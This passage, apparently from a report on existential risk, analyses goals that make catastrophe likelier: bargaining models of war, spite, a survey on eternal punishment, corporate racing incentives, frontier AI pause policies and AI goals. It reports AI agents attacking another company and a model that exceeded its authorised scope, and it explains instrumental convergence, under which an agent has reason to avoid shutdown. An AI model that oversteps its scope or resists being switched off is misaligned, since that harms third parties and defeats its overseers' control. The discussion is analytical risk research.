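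How much a rule excludes matters as much as how long it lasts. A permanent ban on slavery would exclude very few good futures and many terrible ones, so on Greaves's measure it would probably raise the expected value of the future. A permanent creed that dictated what people may read and believe and whom they may marry would exclude nearly everything other people value. Althaus and colleagues draw a similar contrast between a commitment to human rights, which is compatible with many ways of living, and total obedience to a long list of religious rules.

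They would even like some rules to be very hard to change. They propose a founding charter for a world with AGI, and suggest that its most important provision might be a universal ban on deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being. A short list of prohibitions is much safer than a complete doctrine because it leaves people free to revise their views on everything else. But someone still has to interpret the prohibitions. If the interpreters decided that conscious computer programs were not sentient, and nobody could overrule them, the ban would permanently fail to protect those programs.

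A body strong enough to enforce a ban everywhere and forever would also be strong enough to impose a creed, so its own rules would have to limit it. The charter's designers would also have to decide how much influence to give fanatics, who might use an open process to destroy it. Excluding them requires somebody to judge who counts as a fanatic, and that role would appeal to a ruler who wanted to stay in power forever.

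## Goals that make war or mass punishment more likely

Two states can want the same province without either wanting a war. Fighting kills people and destroys some of what they are fighting over, so both would do better to agree beforehand on roughly the division a war would produce. Some goals make such an agreement much harder to reach, because their holders gain from the fighting itself or from the other side's loss.

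### The bargain that both sides prefer to war

The political scientist James Fearon turned this reasoning into a simple model. In the version that Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, sets out, A and B dispute a prize worth 1. A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost the two sides cA and cB. On average A gets p − cA from fighting, so it should accept any larger share. B gets 1 − p − cB, so it should let A have any share smaller than p + cB. Both sides therefore prefer peace to war whenever A's share lies between

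p − cA and p + cB

Suppose the sides are equally strong and each would lose 0.1 of the prize in a war. A accepts any share above 0.4, and B lets A have any share below 0.6. The range of acceptable bargains is 0.2 wide, the sum of the two losses.

The model assumes that the sides can divide the prize finely and don't enjoy gambling with it. Even then, rational governments may fight, mainly for two reasons. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and can gain by bluffing. Neither can be sure that the other will keep to a settlement once the balance of power has shifted. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) adds that both sides may commit in advance to demands that turn out to be incompatible.

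None of this makes a particular war predictable. *War Is in the Error Term*, which builds on Fearon's work, compares explaining why a war broke out to explaining why a coin came up heads. A goal that narrows the range of bargains leaves less room for mistakes, but it doesn't make war certain.

Losses deter decision-makers only to the extent that they feel them. If the leaders in the example each felt only a tenth of their country's losses, the range would shrink to 0.02. Citizens who expect to be the ones killed often hold their leaders back, but not always. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives the example of the tens of thousands of people from more than 80 countries who travelled to Syria to join the Islamic State. It also cites robust evidence that two democracies are much less likely to fight each other than other pairs of states, though the evidence that democracies are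 more peaceful in general is weak.

### Conflict-seeking preferences

Fearon makes an exception for states that enjoy fighting for its own sake. Clifton and colleagues describe a wider set of "conflict-prone" preferences. Extreme forms include pure spite, where an agent acts as if its only aim were to make another agent fail, and unforgivingness, where an agent would rather punish the other side indefinitely than accept anything but its preferred settlement. They think these extremes are unlikely, but milder forms also make war more probable.

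Spiteful preferences differ from goals that merely conflict. Two states may want the same province for its farmland, but neither would object if the other found equally good land elsewhere. A spiteful state would object because it wants its rival to have less.

To put spite into the example, suppose that each side subtracts s times the other's payoff from its own. A share of x is then worth x − s(1 − x) to A. War leaves each side with 0.4 on average, so it is worth 0.4 − 0.4s. A accepts a settlement only if its share is above (0.4 + 0.6s)/(1 + s), and B needs the same for itself. The width of the range becomes

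0.2 × (1 − s)/(1 + s)

This is about 0.067 when s is 0.5, and zero when s is 1. At s = 1, each side cares only about its lead over the other. A war that causes both sides equal losses doesn't change either side's expected lead, so they gain nothing by avoiding it.

The table applies the model to several other goals. The numbers are invented, and both sides are equally strong in every row.

| What the sides want | Shares for A that both accept | Width |
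|---|---|---|
| Each cares only about its own share | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.20 |
| A is spiteful (s = 0.5), B isn't | 0.47 to 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Both are spiteful (s = 0.5) | 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.067 |
| Both care only about their lead (s = 1) | Exactly 0.50 | 0 |
| A enjoys fighting enough to offset its losses | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.10 |
| A wants control, which takes at least 0.75 | None | None |

If only A is spiteful, the range moves in A's favour, because B has to offer more to keep the peace. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a related advantage in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*. Others may give in to an agent if they believe it will accept large losses in a conflict. A side that gives up its spite may therefore get worse deals.

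Spite also makes overconfidence more dangerous. Without spite, both sides in the example could overestimate their chances of winning by almost 10 percentage points and still settle. When s is 0.5, an error of just over 3 points on each side leaves no settlement that both would accept.

More destructive weapons widen the bargaining range if s is below 1. If each side would lose 0.4 in a war instead of 0.1, two sides with s = 0.5 would have a range about 0.27 wide, which is wider than the range for unspiteful rivals who would each lose 0.1. This is somewhat reassuring in a world with nuclear weapons. But at s = 1, the range is zero however destructive the war would be.

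### Revenge, sacred values and the wish to dominate

According to Macé and colleagues, it is rare to want to do serious harm to people regardless of who they are or what they have done. Hatred of a particular group is more common and seems to have played a large part in genocides. The wish to punish wrongdoers is almost universal.

Punishment can be a sensible instrumental goal, because a reputation for hitting back deters attacks. But Macé and colleagues cite a review finding that people don't seem to think about deterrence when they decide how to take revenge, and sometimes take it in ways that would deter nobody. An actor who punishes only to deter can stop once the danger has passed. For a vengeful actor, s might be close to zero before the first attack and high afterwards, so a dispute that left plenty of room for compromise in peacetime could leave none after a week of fighting. If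 so, revenge may do more to prolong wars than to start them.

A sacred value is something its holder refuses to trade for anything else. The Temple Mount in Jerusalem is the holiest site in Judaism, and the Al-Aqsa Mosque, the third holiest in Islam, stands on it. If only one side in a dispute held such a place sacred, the other could give it up in return for land or money, but when both do, no division satisfies them, and an offer of money can make things worse because it looks like an insult.

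Fearon doubts that many disputes are truly indivisible. States usually argue about several things at once, so they can trade one for another, and in principle they could take turns or draw lots. He notes that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts without a war. But a lottery only works if the loser accepts the result. For this kind of reason, Powell (2006) argues that indivisible issues are really commitment problems. A believer who thinks any concession is a betrayal would be especially unlikely to accept losing a lottery.

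Leaders who compromise can be killed for it. Religious fundamentalists from their own side assassinated Egypt's president Anwar Sadat and Israel's prime minister Yitzhak Rabin, both of whom had sought peace. These cases support Fearon's view that domestic politics is often the real obstacle to dividing an issue. They also show that a few people with sacred values can block a bargain their government would accept.

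Althaus and colleagues argue that ideological fanaticism worsens four of five common causes of war, and they see little effect on the fifth, private information. They suggest that fanatics' threats are easier to believe than their promises, which makes any settlement with them fragile. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands, partly because it didn't trust Stalin not to demand more, and the two countries went to war. The example is not clear evidence about fanaticism, since a small country might reasonably distrust any powerful neighbour that asked for strategic territory.

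A wish to dominate can take two forms in the model. A ruler who cares about status wants to rank above others, which pushes s towards 1. A ruler who wants control may see no value in half a province and so prefer a gamble on all of it. Fearon compares leaders who like such gambles to compulsive gamblers and doubts that there have been many, though he allows that Hitler may have been one.

### From war to existential catastrophe

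A preference for conflict belongs to order 1 rather than order 0 because even a very destructive war would normally leave survivors who could rebuild. The most direct route from war to existential catastrophe is escalation. Althaus and colleagues warn that war makes nuclear escalation and the use of biological weapons more likely. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* adds that automated military systems could miscalculate and escalate a conflict nobody intended to widen.

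Arms races can increase the danger before any fighting starts. Martin expects advanced AI to speed up weapons development and make competition between great powers seem more all-or-nothing. That undermines the bargain in the model, because a small lead today might bring total control later. A state that is falling behind then has a reason to attack early, unless its rival can credibly promise not to exploit the lead. Fearon argues that the rival's inability to make this promise, rather than the shift in power itself, causes preventive wars between rational states.

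War also damages cooperation, possibly for decades. Governments at war are unlikely to warn each other about a new disease or agree on limits to dangerous research. Althaus and colleagues are most concerned about a war during the development of AGI, when a few hasty decisions could have permanent effects.

Nobody has a precise estimate of the total risk. The 80,000 Hours range of 0.05 to 2 per cent covers only existential catastrophes directly due to war in the next century. If there is a 50 per cent chance of a great-power war in that period, the range implies that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 25 such wars would end in existential catastrophe. History offers almost no evidence for choosing between these figures.

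Martin considers war the biggest threat among the ways people might misuse advanced AI, and rates its plausibility as moderate and its severity as high. These ratings come from intuition. The report also draws on a 2019 survey of researchers about several AI disaster scenarios, including war. The researchers disagreed substantially about which was most likely, and their median confidence in their own estimates was 2 out of 7. The survey also predates recent progress in AI.

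The indirect effects of a great-power war might be as large as the direct ones, so an estimate of direct deaths alone could miss much of the danger. To illustrate, if other dangers created a 10 per cent risk of existential catastrophe over the century and a war increased that risk by a tenth, the war would add one percentage point without killing everyone itself.

### The survey on eternal punishment

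Some people would want their enemies to suffer even after defeating them. To find out how common this is, Althaus and colleagues surveyed 3,082 adults online in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. They kept 1,084 respondents, about 35 per cent, after excluding those who failed attention checks, did not report answering with complete honesty, gave an invalid age or gave percentages that clearly contradicted each other.

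A respondent had to give three answers to count as "consistent and concerning":

- Agree, with at least 5 on a 7-point scale, that people should create hell if it doesn't exist, so that all evil people suffer extremely for ever.
- Choose "Forever" as the length of time for which the most evil people should feel unbearable pain.
- Say that at least 1 per cent of people in the world deserve unbearable pain for ever.

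Between 11 and 14 per cent did so in the US, the UK and Pakistan, and between 19 and 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. One per cent of humanity is more than 80 million people, so these respondents had more people in mind than a few notorious tyrants. Two other versions of the opening statement, about creating a system of eternal pain, produced similar or slightly lower figures.

Careless answers can't easily explain the whole result. A person choosing at random among the 11 durations would meet all three conditions only about 4 per cent of the time. Someone who always chose the most extreme answer would meet them every time, but would probably also have said that everyone deserves an extremely happy life, so the check for contradictory percentages would have excluded them.

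The differences between countries are less reliable. If the six samples were equal in size, each would have about 180 people, and a figure of 12 per cent would have a sampling error of roughly 5 percentage points either way. Online panels also don't represent whole populations. In the US, 39 per cent of the respondents from one recruitment site were atheist or agnostic, compared with about 14 per cent from another.

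Pakistan had the worst data, with only 13 per cent of respondents passing the checks. Among those who passed, 51 per cent agreed with creating hell, 25 per cent also chose "Forever", and 10.5 per cent met all three conditions. Pakistan's low final figure may therefore reflect inconsistent answers more than milder views.

### What the answers predict

Althaus and colleagues suspect that many respondents read the question about hell quickly and were only expressing disapproval of evil people. Others may have thought of hell as a deterrent, which would make the punishment an instrumental goal. Even a vivid wish may never lead to action. For example, the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky has described in detail the tortures he imagines for Hitler, but insists he would never want to carry them out.

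Religious belief doesn't straightforwardly lead people to act on such wishes either. Christianity and Islam both teach that judgement belongs to God, and Althaus and colleagues know of no serious theologian who has proposed building a hell. Most believers would probably consider the idea blasphemous. Althaus and colleagues still worry that a few fanatics might want to make scripture literally true. A secular ruler could also want eternal punishment for traitors, and the high rate in China, where most people are atheist or agnostic, suggests that the wish doesn't depend on religion.

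The best reason to take the survey seriously is that technology could make it easier for people to carry out their wishes. Althaus and colleagues point out that a person with a sufficiently powerful AI might only have to say what they want, much as they would in a survey. Obstacles such as squeamishness or the need for thousands of willing guards would then matter much less.

Very few people would ever have the power to create hell, and they wouldn't be a random sample of the public. Support for creating hell correlated at 0.25 with sadism and at 0.26 to 0.37 with several measures of fanaticism. These correlations are far too weak to identify dangerous individuals. But if sadists and fanatics are more likely than others to seize power, support for eternal punishment could be more common among rulers than among the public.

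### Outcomes worse than extinction

If a ruler created such a system, the result could be worse than having no future. Researchers call the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale "s-risk". This outcome and extinction both belong to order 0, so the three orders don't separate them.

The difference can be very large. Suppose again that a free future is worth 100 and extinction 0, and that a future of mass punishment is worth −200. Extinction then loses 100 and mass punishment loses 300, so a 0.5 per cent chance of mass punishment has an expected loss of 1.5, compared with 1 for a 1 per cent chance of extinction. An analyst who compared only the orders and probabilities would rank the two dangers the wrong way round.

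A regime that controlled only a small part of the world could cancel out the value of the whole future. If a future that went well were worth 100, and the regime used 1 per cent of humanity's resources to create suffering worth −100, the other 99 per cent would be worth 99 and the total would be −1. Whether 1 per cent of resources could do that much harm depends on how intense the suffering could be and how heavily one weighs it against happiness. Many people would reject these numbers.

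The simplest improvement to the classification is to record the value of the outcome as well as its order and probability. It would also help to mark goals that require living victims. Buhler's narrow definition helps identify these because it covers actors who value punishment or harm for its own sake. Some protections against extinction wouldn't stop such actors. For example, a shelter that keeps people alive through a nuclear winter wouldn't protect them from a ruler who wants them alive in order to punish them.

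A goal of mass punishment can also make war more likely, by making surrender unbearable for the intended victims. Suppose that B, the intended victim, values winning at 1 and being at the punisher's mercy at −1, and that fighting a war would reduce either value by 0.1. If B has only a 10 per cent chance of victory, fighting has an expected value of −0.9, which is still better than the −1 of surrender.

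## Ordinary goals pursued by powerful institutions

An oil company, a defence ministry or a research laboratory can make existential catastrophe more likely without wishing anyone harm. It only has to pursue an ordinary goal, such as profit, security, prestige or another term in office, while keeping most of the benefit and leaving most of the risk to other people.

### Private gain and shared risk

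Suppose that a project would bring its owner a gain of 10 and create an expected loss of 1,000, spread across everyone. If the owner bears one thousandth of that loss, its own share is 1. The owner comes out 9 ahead and proceeds, although the world as a whole, counting the owner's gain, loses 990. More generally, an actor that gains g and bears a share s of an expected loss L will act against the common interest whenever

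sL < g < L

In the example, this covers any gain between 1 and 1,000. The owner can know all the figures and still come out ahead.

Self-preservation may not restrain the people in charge, even though extinction would kill them too. If a project adds a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction, its chief executive faces an added 0.1 per cent chance of death, and some mountaineers accept more than that for a single summit. Across 8 billion people, the same added risk amounts to an expected loss of 8 million lives.

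Courts often narrow this kind of gap by making whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards. Extinction would leave no court and nobody to compensate, and a collapse of civilisation would bankrupt any company long before it had paid for the damage. So the charge has to be made before the project starts. In the example, any charge above 9 would stop the project. But somebody would have to estimate the expected loss, and the owner often knows the most about it and has the least reason to disclose it.

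Pursuing security, like pursuing profit, can benefit one actor while putting others at risk. A large nuclear arsenal gives a state's citizens some protection, but a nuclear winter would also starve people in countries that took no part in the war. Similarly, the first scientist to publish a dangerous result gets the credit, while everyone shares the risk that someone will misuse it.

Much of the risk from a politician's decisions falls on whoever governs later. If a severe pandemic has a 2 per cent chance of starting in any year, a health minister who cuts the emergency stockpile and serves three years has about a 94 per cent chance of leaving office before one starts. *Hiding in Plain Sight* attributes the neglect of existential risks largely to the dogmas of military and political elites and to an "optimistic preference for short-term results".

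### When restraint hands the lead to a rival

Competition can push an actor into a risk it would rather avoid. Suppose companies A and B are competing for a new market that is worth 10 to a company that leads it alone, or 5 to each company if neither leads. Each company that continues to develop a risky product imposes an expected loss of 1 on both companies and a much larger one on outsiders. The table gives A's result first and B's second.

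| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 5, 5 | −1, 9 |
| **A continues** | 9, −1 | 3, 3 |

A and B each get more by continuing, whatever the other does. Both therefore continue and get 3 each, although both would have preferred to pause and get 5 each. An agreement that each could verify would help them and everyone else.

That depends on how much the companies would lose by pausing together. If customers and investors went elsewhere during a joint pause, leaving each company with only 2, both would prefer the race. They would then never agree to pause, and only outsiders would have a reason to demand it.

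In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculations indicated that it would not. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what the leaders of the American bomb project would have done if the calculations had instead shown a 1 per cent chance of ending all life, and settling the matter had required another ten years of study. They would have wanted humanity to wait, but they would also have feared that Hitler wouldn't, and Bostrom thinks they might have gone ahead to prevent a Nazi monopoly.

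Fear of a rival can sustain a race even when the fear is mistaken. A footnote cites Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, who said that the physicist Werner Heisenberg discussed a runaway reaction with Hitler. This may have further dampened Hitler's interest in the bomb. The Americans in Bostrom's scenario might therefore have risked all life on Earth to beat a rival who was already losing interest.

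### Kemp's agents of doom

Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks these incentives are at work in a small number of organisations. In *Agents of Doom*, a 2021 article for BBC Future, he traced the danger of global catastrophe from nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies to the same source, "secretive, unchecked, power" (quoted by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, CSER).

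In later remarks in the Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, Kemp blames these threats on the military-industrial complex, big technology companies and the fossil fuel industry, rather than on humanity as a whole or human nature.

Some sources of existential risk are concentrated in a few institutions. The United States and Russia hold almost 90 per cent of the world's nuclear weapons, and only a few companies can afford to train the most powerful AI models. About 100 fossil fuel producers account for most carbon dioxide emissions, including those from fuel their customers burn. Counting emissions by driver or household instead makes responsibility look widely shared. Both counts are accurate, but producers also influence demand. Fossil fuel companies knew about global warming for decades while funding campaigns that cast doubt on it.

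Kemp also calls these organisations "psychopathic", which seems unnecessary. Managers with ordinary consciences act the same way when they face the sums above, and replacing them would not change the sums. His preferred remedy, more democratic control, would help where secrecy conceals a risk that voters would reject, but less where voters want the benefit too. Elected governments built several of the world's nuclear arsenals, and voters often punish politicians who raise the price of petrol.

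In the SERI conference report, Paul Edwards uses "agents of doom" for people who set out to kill vast numbers, such as Hitler and Asahara, which is nearly the opposite of what Kemp meant by the phrase.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Kemp looks at who holds dangerous technology now, while Bostrom asks what would happen if someone discovered a worse one. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

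The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no world institution can reliably solve the gravest disputes between states, and people have a wide range of motives. Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. Humanity might recover from either, so the hypothesis could be true without an existential catastrophe. Bostrom mentions a stricter version that requires an existential catastrophe.

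Bostrom describes several ways a world could be vulnerable. In "easy nukes", almost anyone can make a nuclear bomb from common materials. Most people wouldn't, but Bostrom thinks more than one person in a million may belong to an "apocalyptic residual" that no punishment would deter. That would be over 8,000 people today, enough to destroy many cities without coordinating.

In Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, the danger comes from a few states with normal motives. During the Cold War, neither superpower could expect to escape retaliation, because submarines and some other weapons were hard to find. Bostrom imagines that submarines had instead been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. The side that struck first would then have destroyed the other and survived fairly well, or at least have expected to survive. Two governments that wanted only to be safe could each have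 concluded that they had to attack.

In the hypothetical scenario "worse global warming", the climate responds several times more strongly to carbon dioxide than it really does, so temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C. No single actor can devastate civilisation in this scenario, but hundreds of millions of people each add a little to the problem by driving or heating their homes.

Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a fraction X of their annual income, but causes civilisation to collapse if half of humanity takes it. He suspects that an X of less than 1 per cent would be enough to tempt half of us. Even if people became so altruistic that it took 2 per cent to tempt half of them, this would prevent collapse only when the saving was between 1 and 2 per cent.

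Changing what people want would do more good with "safe first strike" than with "easy nukes". With "safe first strike", making even two or three governments more peaceful could help greatly. With "easy nukes", it would achieve little, because nobody knows how many people willing to cause destruction it would take to bring about disaster. Suppose that 10,000 such people exist, and that the number needed could be anything from one to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving their number prevents disaster only if the number needed is between 5,000 and 10,000, which has a probability of about 7.5 per cent. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of such people would reduce the risk by 5 or 10 per cent.

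He therefore looks to much stronger policing and global governance, including the ability to monitor everyone constantly. He acknowledges that this could help despots, and that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end permanently. Kemp blames this kind of unchecked power for the danger, although without it a first-strike problem might remain unsolved.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true. It would be difficult to refute because it claims only that a black ball will appear at some point, and no number of safe inventions could show that the next one will be safe. It is more useful for asking, about each new technology, whose motives would have to change.

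### Where institutions and would-be destroyers meet

Torres wants to combine Kemp's approach with the study of would-be destroyers, because getting safely through this century requires dealing with both. The strongest reason to combine them is that institutions build the tools that would-be destroyers lack. Bostrom imagines that a leading laboratory seeking prestige publishes a biological result in a scientific journal, and that a blogger seeking attention then explains how anyone could use it to cause mass destruction. Only a reader who later acts on that explanation needs to want to kill anyone. A study limited to either omnicidal people or powerful institutions might therefore cover only part of this sequence.

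A combined approach would also help identify some remedies that work on both. If the laboratory had needed permission to publish, the reader's wishes might never have mattered. A combined approach would help less with "safe first strike", which needs no malicious person at any stage.

### The companies at the AI frontier

The companies that build the most capable AI systems are an unusually clear case, because several of them compete to develop a technology they publicly describe as potentially catastrophic.

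Their stated aims are benevolent. OpenAI's 2018 charter gives its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI also expresses concern there about a late race that leaves no time for safety precautions, and promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first and to assist it. Anthropic argued in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that research on the safety of frontier models requires an organisation that can work with them. A world in which AGI benefited everyone would have avoided catastrophe, so the danger lies mostly in the instrumental goals of staying at the frontier and earning enough to do so.

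Those goals conflicted with Anthropic's earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

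The table of the two companies shows one reason for this. A developer with a rival close behind loses its lead by pausing, and the rival may build the dangerous system anyway. Bostrom anticipated this dilemma in a footnote, where a leading developer must either launch its AI before it is safe or give way to someone willing to take greater risks. But a pledge to pause matters most in a close race, and one that applies only when a company is far ahead restrains it only when it has little to lose by stopping.

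The defence that a less careful rival would do it anyway depends on how the rival reacts. Suppose a careless company working alone would create a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, and a careful one 2 per cent. If the careful company joins in and has an even chance of winning, the average risk falls to 3.5 per cent. But if the race makes both companies hurry, raising their risks to 8 and 4 per cent, the average is 6 per cent, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out. Nobody has good measurements of this effect, so the argument is hard to settle, which is convenient for everyone who uses it.

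OpenAI voluntarily paused some training within six months of the news site Transformer's February 2026 article on Anthropic's change, *The end of voluntary pauses*. After its agents attacked another company in July 2026, OpenAI suspended some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, after further incidents, it announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) reports that it would resume training only once confident that it had additional safeguards. Days later, Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that the company had abandoned plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised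 scope in internal tests.

These decisions delayed products, so they count against the idea that OpenAI will accept any risk to stay ahead. They are weaker evidence about how it would handle existential risk. When a company's agents break into somebody's computers, the company can expect angry customers, investigations and lawsuits, so it bears a large share of the loss. The simple model predicts a pause in that case, but much less caution about a small chance of killing everyone, where nearly all the loss falls on other people. OpenAI also decided for itself when to stop and what would justify starting again.

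On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for global cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators unilaterally. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", as Yeni Şafak reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't needed and said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

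Anthropic's unilateral promise was to admit evaluators, which would lose it the least ground because a company can do so without slowing down. Coordinating the pace requires other companies to agree, and one large company can prevent that by refusing. Leading companies do benefit from a slowdown that holds everyone in place, and in the table that benefit also makes an agreement possible, because both companies do better by pausing together.

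*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) instead criticises who makes these choices, arguing that it is highly risky to give a tiny minority privileged influence over the fate of the species. It also argues that the dominant approach to existential risk suits elites who contribute to the danger. Under Bostrom's older definitions, if humanity lived well for a billion years without major technological progress, that would count as an existential catastrophe, much as extinction would. Someone who accepts this has a reason to regard a permanent halt to AI as a disaster and to keep building. That reason does not apply to a pause of a few years, which would forfeit very little of a billion-year future.

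### The objection that almost every goal counts

If a company's desire for profit counts as a risk-conducive goal, it is hard to say whose goals don't. The pension fund that owns its shares wants a return, its customers want a better product, and the electrician who wires its data centre wants to be paid.

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, would add many more people. They argue that researchers pay too much attention to sudden events that could kill everyone, and too little to slow combinations of ordinary failures. They treat existential risk as a product:

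risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is a source of danger, a vulnerability is a weakness that makes us more likely to succumb to it, and exposure is the extent to which the two can meet. Risk is the product of all three, so halving any one of them halves the risk. A finance ministry that leaves hospitals short of staff can therefore raise the risk as much as a laboratory that creates a hazard. Liu and colleagues include both "passive" vulnerabilities, which come from a failure to act, and "active" ones, which come from badly chosen action. They suggest that AI could add to the danger through unemployment or propaganda, if these made governments less able to cooperate.

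This breadth suits their purpose of finding more places where law and policy could help. But it is a serious fault in a list of dangerous goals, because a list that includes everyone can't be used to decide which actors to examine.

The most obvious way to shorten the list is to set a probability threshold, such as counting a goal only if pursuing it adds at least 1 in 10,000 to the chance of existential catastrophe this century. This excludes the electrician. It also excludes a project that adds 1 in 20,000, although with 8 billion people alive that is an expected loss of 400,000 lives. And if 1,000 actors each add 1 in 100,000, all of them are exempt even though together they create a risk of about 1 per cent. The category "Worse global warming" would then contain no risk-conducive goals. The threshold therefore has to apply to the combined risk from everyone who does the same thing, but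 it is unclear what counts as the same thing. Ten AI companies might exceed the threshold together, yet each could argue that its methods are different.

Comparing the risk with what it would be otherwise avoids the need for an arbitrary number, but it gives institutions an easy excuse. Suppose three companies are building the same unsafe system and any one of them would finish it. If one stops, the other two carry on and the risk stays the same. By this test, no single company raises the risk, although the danger would disappear if all three stopped. The solution is to make the comparison twice, once for the company alone and once for everyone in its position. If the risk falls only when they all stop, reducing it will take an agreement or a law, and appeals to a single company's conscience will achieve very little.

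The remaining test is whether the actor knows about the risk and accepts it. This separates an AI company whose founders have warned of catastrophe from a commuter who has never thought about it. It also excludes people who took reasonable care and were unlucky. Bostrom has a category for technologies with a hidden danger that would devastate civilisation even if everyone involved coordinated well and believed the benefits outweighed the costs. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test shows how scientists could miss such a danger. American scientists predicted a yield of about 6 megatons, and the actual yield was 15.

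An institution can pass such a test by avoiding the knowledge. Its managers may decline to commission a study, or keep the results in a department that has no say in the decision. "Knew, or could easily have found out" is a better standard, and courts already apply similar standards to negligence. By that standard, the scientists who checked Teller's worry behaved well, though they were less certain than one might hope. The report that the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, commissioned on the question is dated 1946, the year after the first nuclear explosion, and it ends by calling further work "highly desirable".

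The table applies the three tests to some ordinary goals. The answers are rough judgements, and the threshold is 1 in 10,000 over a century.

| Actor and goal | Above the threshold? | Would the risk fall if this actor alone stopped? | Knows and accepts the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company that wants to lead the frontier | Probably, but disputed | Disputed | Yes |
| State that keeps nuclear missiles ready for instant launch | Probably | Yes, unless it tempts an enemy to strike first | Yes |
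| Minister who cuts pandemic stockpiles to save money | Probably not | Slightly | Depends on the advice received |
| Commuter who wants a cheap journey | No | Hardly at all | Partly |
| Physicist who wants to run a new collision experiment | Almost certainly not | Hardly at all | Knows of it and judges it negligible |

The double comparison is the most useful of the three for deciding what to do about a goal, because it indicates whether to approach one actor or all of them. Knowledge matters more for assigning blame. The class will still include many decent people whichever of these two is used.

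A company that knowingly accepts a 0.1 per cent chance of human extinction accepts it on behalf of 8 billion people, almost none of whom took part in the decision. Cremer and Kemp want many more people to help decide, through surveys and public deliberation, which risks are worth taking. This would be slow, and a country whose public agreed to wait would still need some way to stop a rival whose public had not.

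## Goals of AI systems

Companies give their AI systems goals, and a system may pursue them in ways that nobody at the company wanted. The classifications differ on whether such a system is an actor or only a tool that human actors use.

### Tool or actor

Torres classifies AI as a tool or an agent, depending on its abilities. A limited system is a tool that a terrorist or a government might use, while a system with human-level intelligence or more is an agent. Counting such systems as agents has the advantage of covering disasters that no human intended. Torres accepts that someone might build a malevolent machine, on purpose or by mistake, but thinks a machine is less likely to destroy humanity out of malevolence than because people are in the way of some other goal.

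The 2023 paper that introduced risk-conducive preferences covers only AI that does what a human actor intends. This scope keeps attention on people, whom a company can refuse to hire and a government can arrest, but it doesn't help when a system departs from its instructions.

Buhler's narrower definition excludes machines that value things like paperclips and focuses on those most likely to want living victims. The excluded machines could still be dangerous, because, as *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* points out, even an amoral system might threaten to create suffering digital people if the threat served its goals. That classification puts AI that seeks power against human wishes in a separate branch from AI that helps a dictator or makes war more likely.

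Torres's broad category works best for a list of dangerous goals, provided that each entry records both what people asked the system to do and what it actually pursues. Prevention can focus on the people if the two match, but if they differ, even perfect screening of those people would not remove the danger.

### Two theses about intelligent machines

According to the orthogonality thesis, a high level of intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. Torres derives it from a standard definition of intelligence as the ability to find the means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. That definition allows for a highly intelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, or one that believes God wants it to rid the Earth of humans.

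Some philosophers object to the orthogonality thesis because they think a sufficiently intelligent being would discover moral truths and act on them. The thesis's definition of intelligence can't settle this, because it excludes moral insight. But many intelligent people understand morality and still behave badly, so it would be unwise to rely on a machine's moral insight for protection. A bigger limitation of the thesis is that it covers which goals are possible, not which are likely. Likelihood depends partly on developers, who don't choose goals at random and who train their systems on human writing and approval.

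Good intentions may not be enough either. Torres imagines a superintelligence that wants to eliminate human sadness and does so by eliminating humans.

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, many different goals give an agent reason to pursue the same few means. More resources help with almost any project, so a machine whose goal is to make paperclips could have reason to use the atoms in human bodies. An agent also has reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't then finish its project. Bostrom's list of these means includes improving one's own abilities and keeping one's present goals as well.

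The argument for catastrophe depends on both the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis. If orthogonality is true, we can't assume that a clever machine will care about people. Instrumental convergence explains why a machine that doesn't care about people might still come into conflict with them.

### One hundred paperclips or as many as possible

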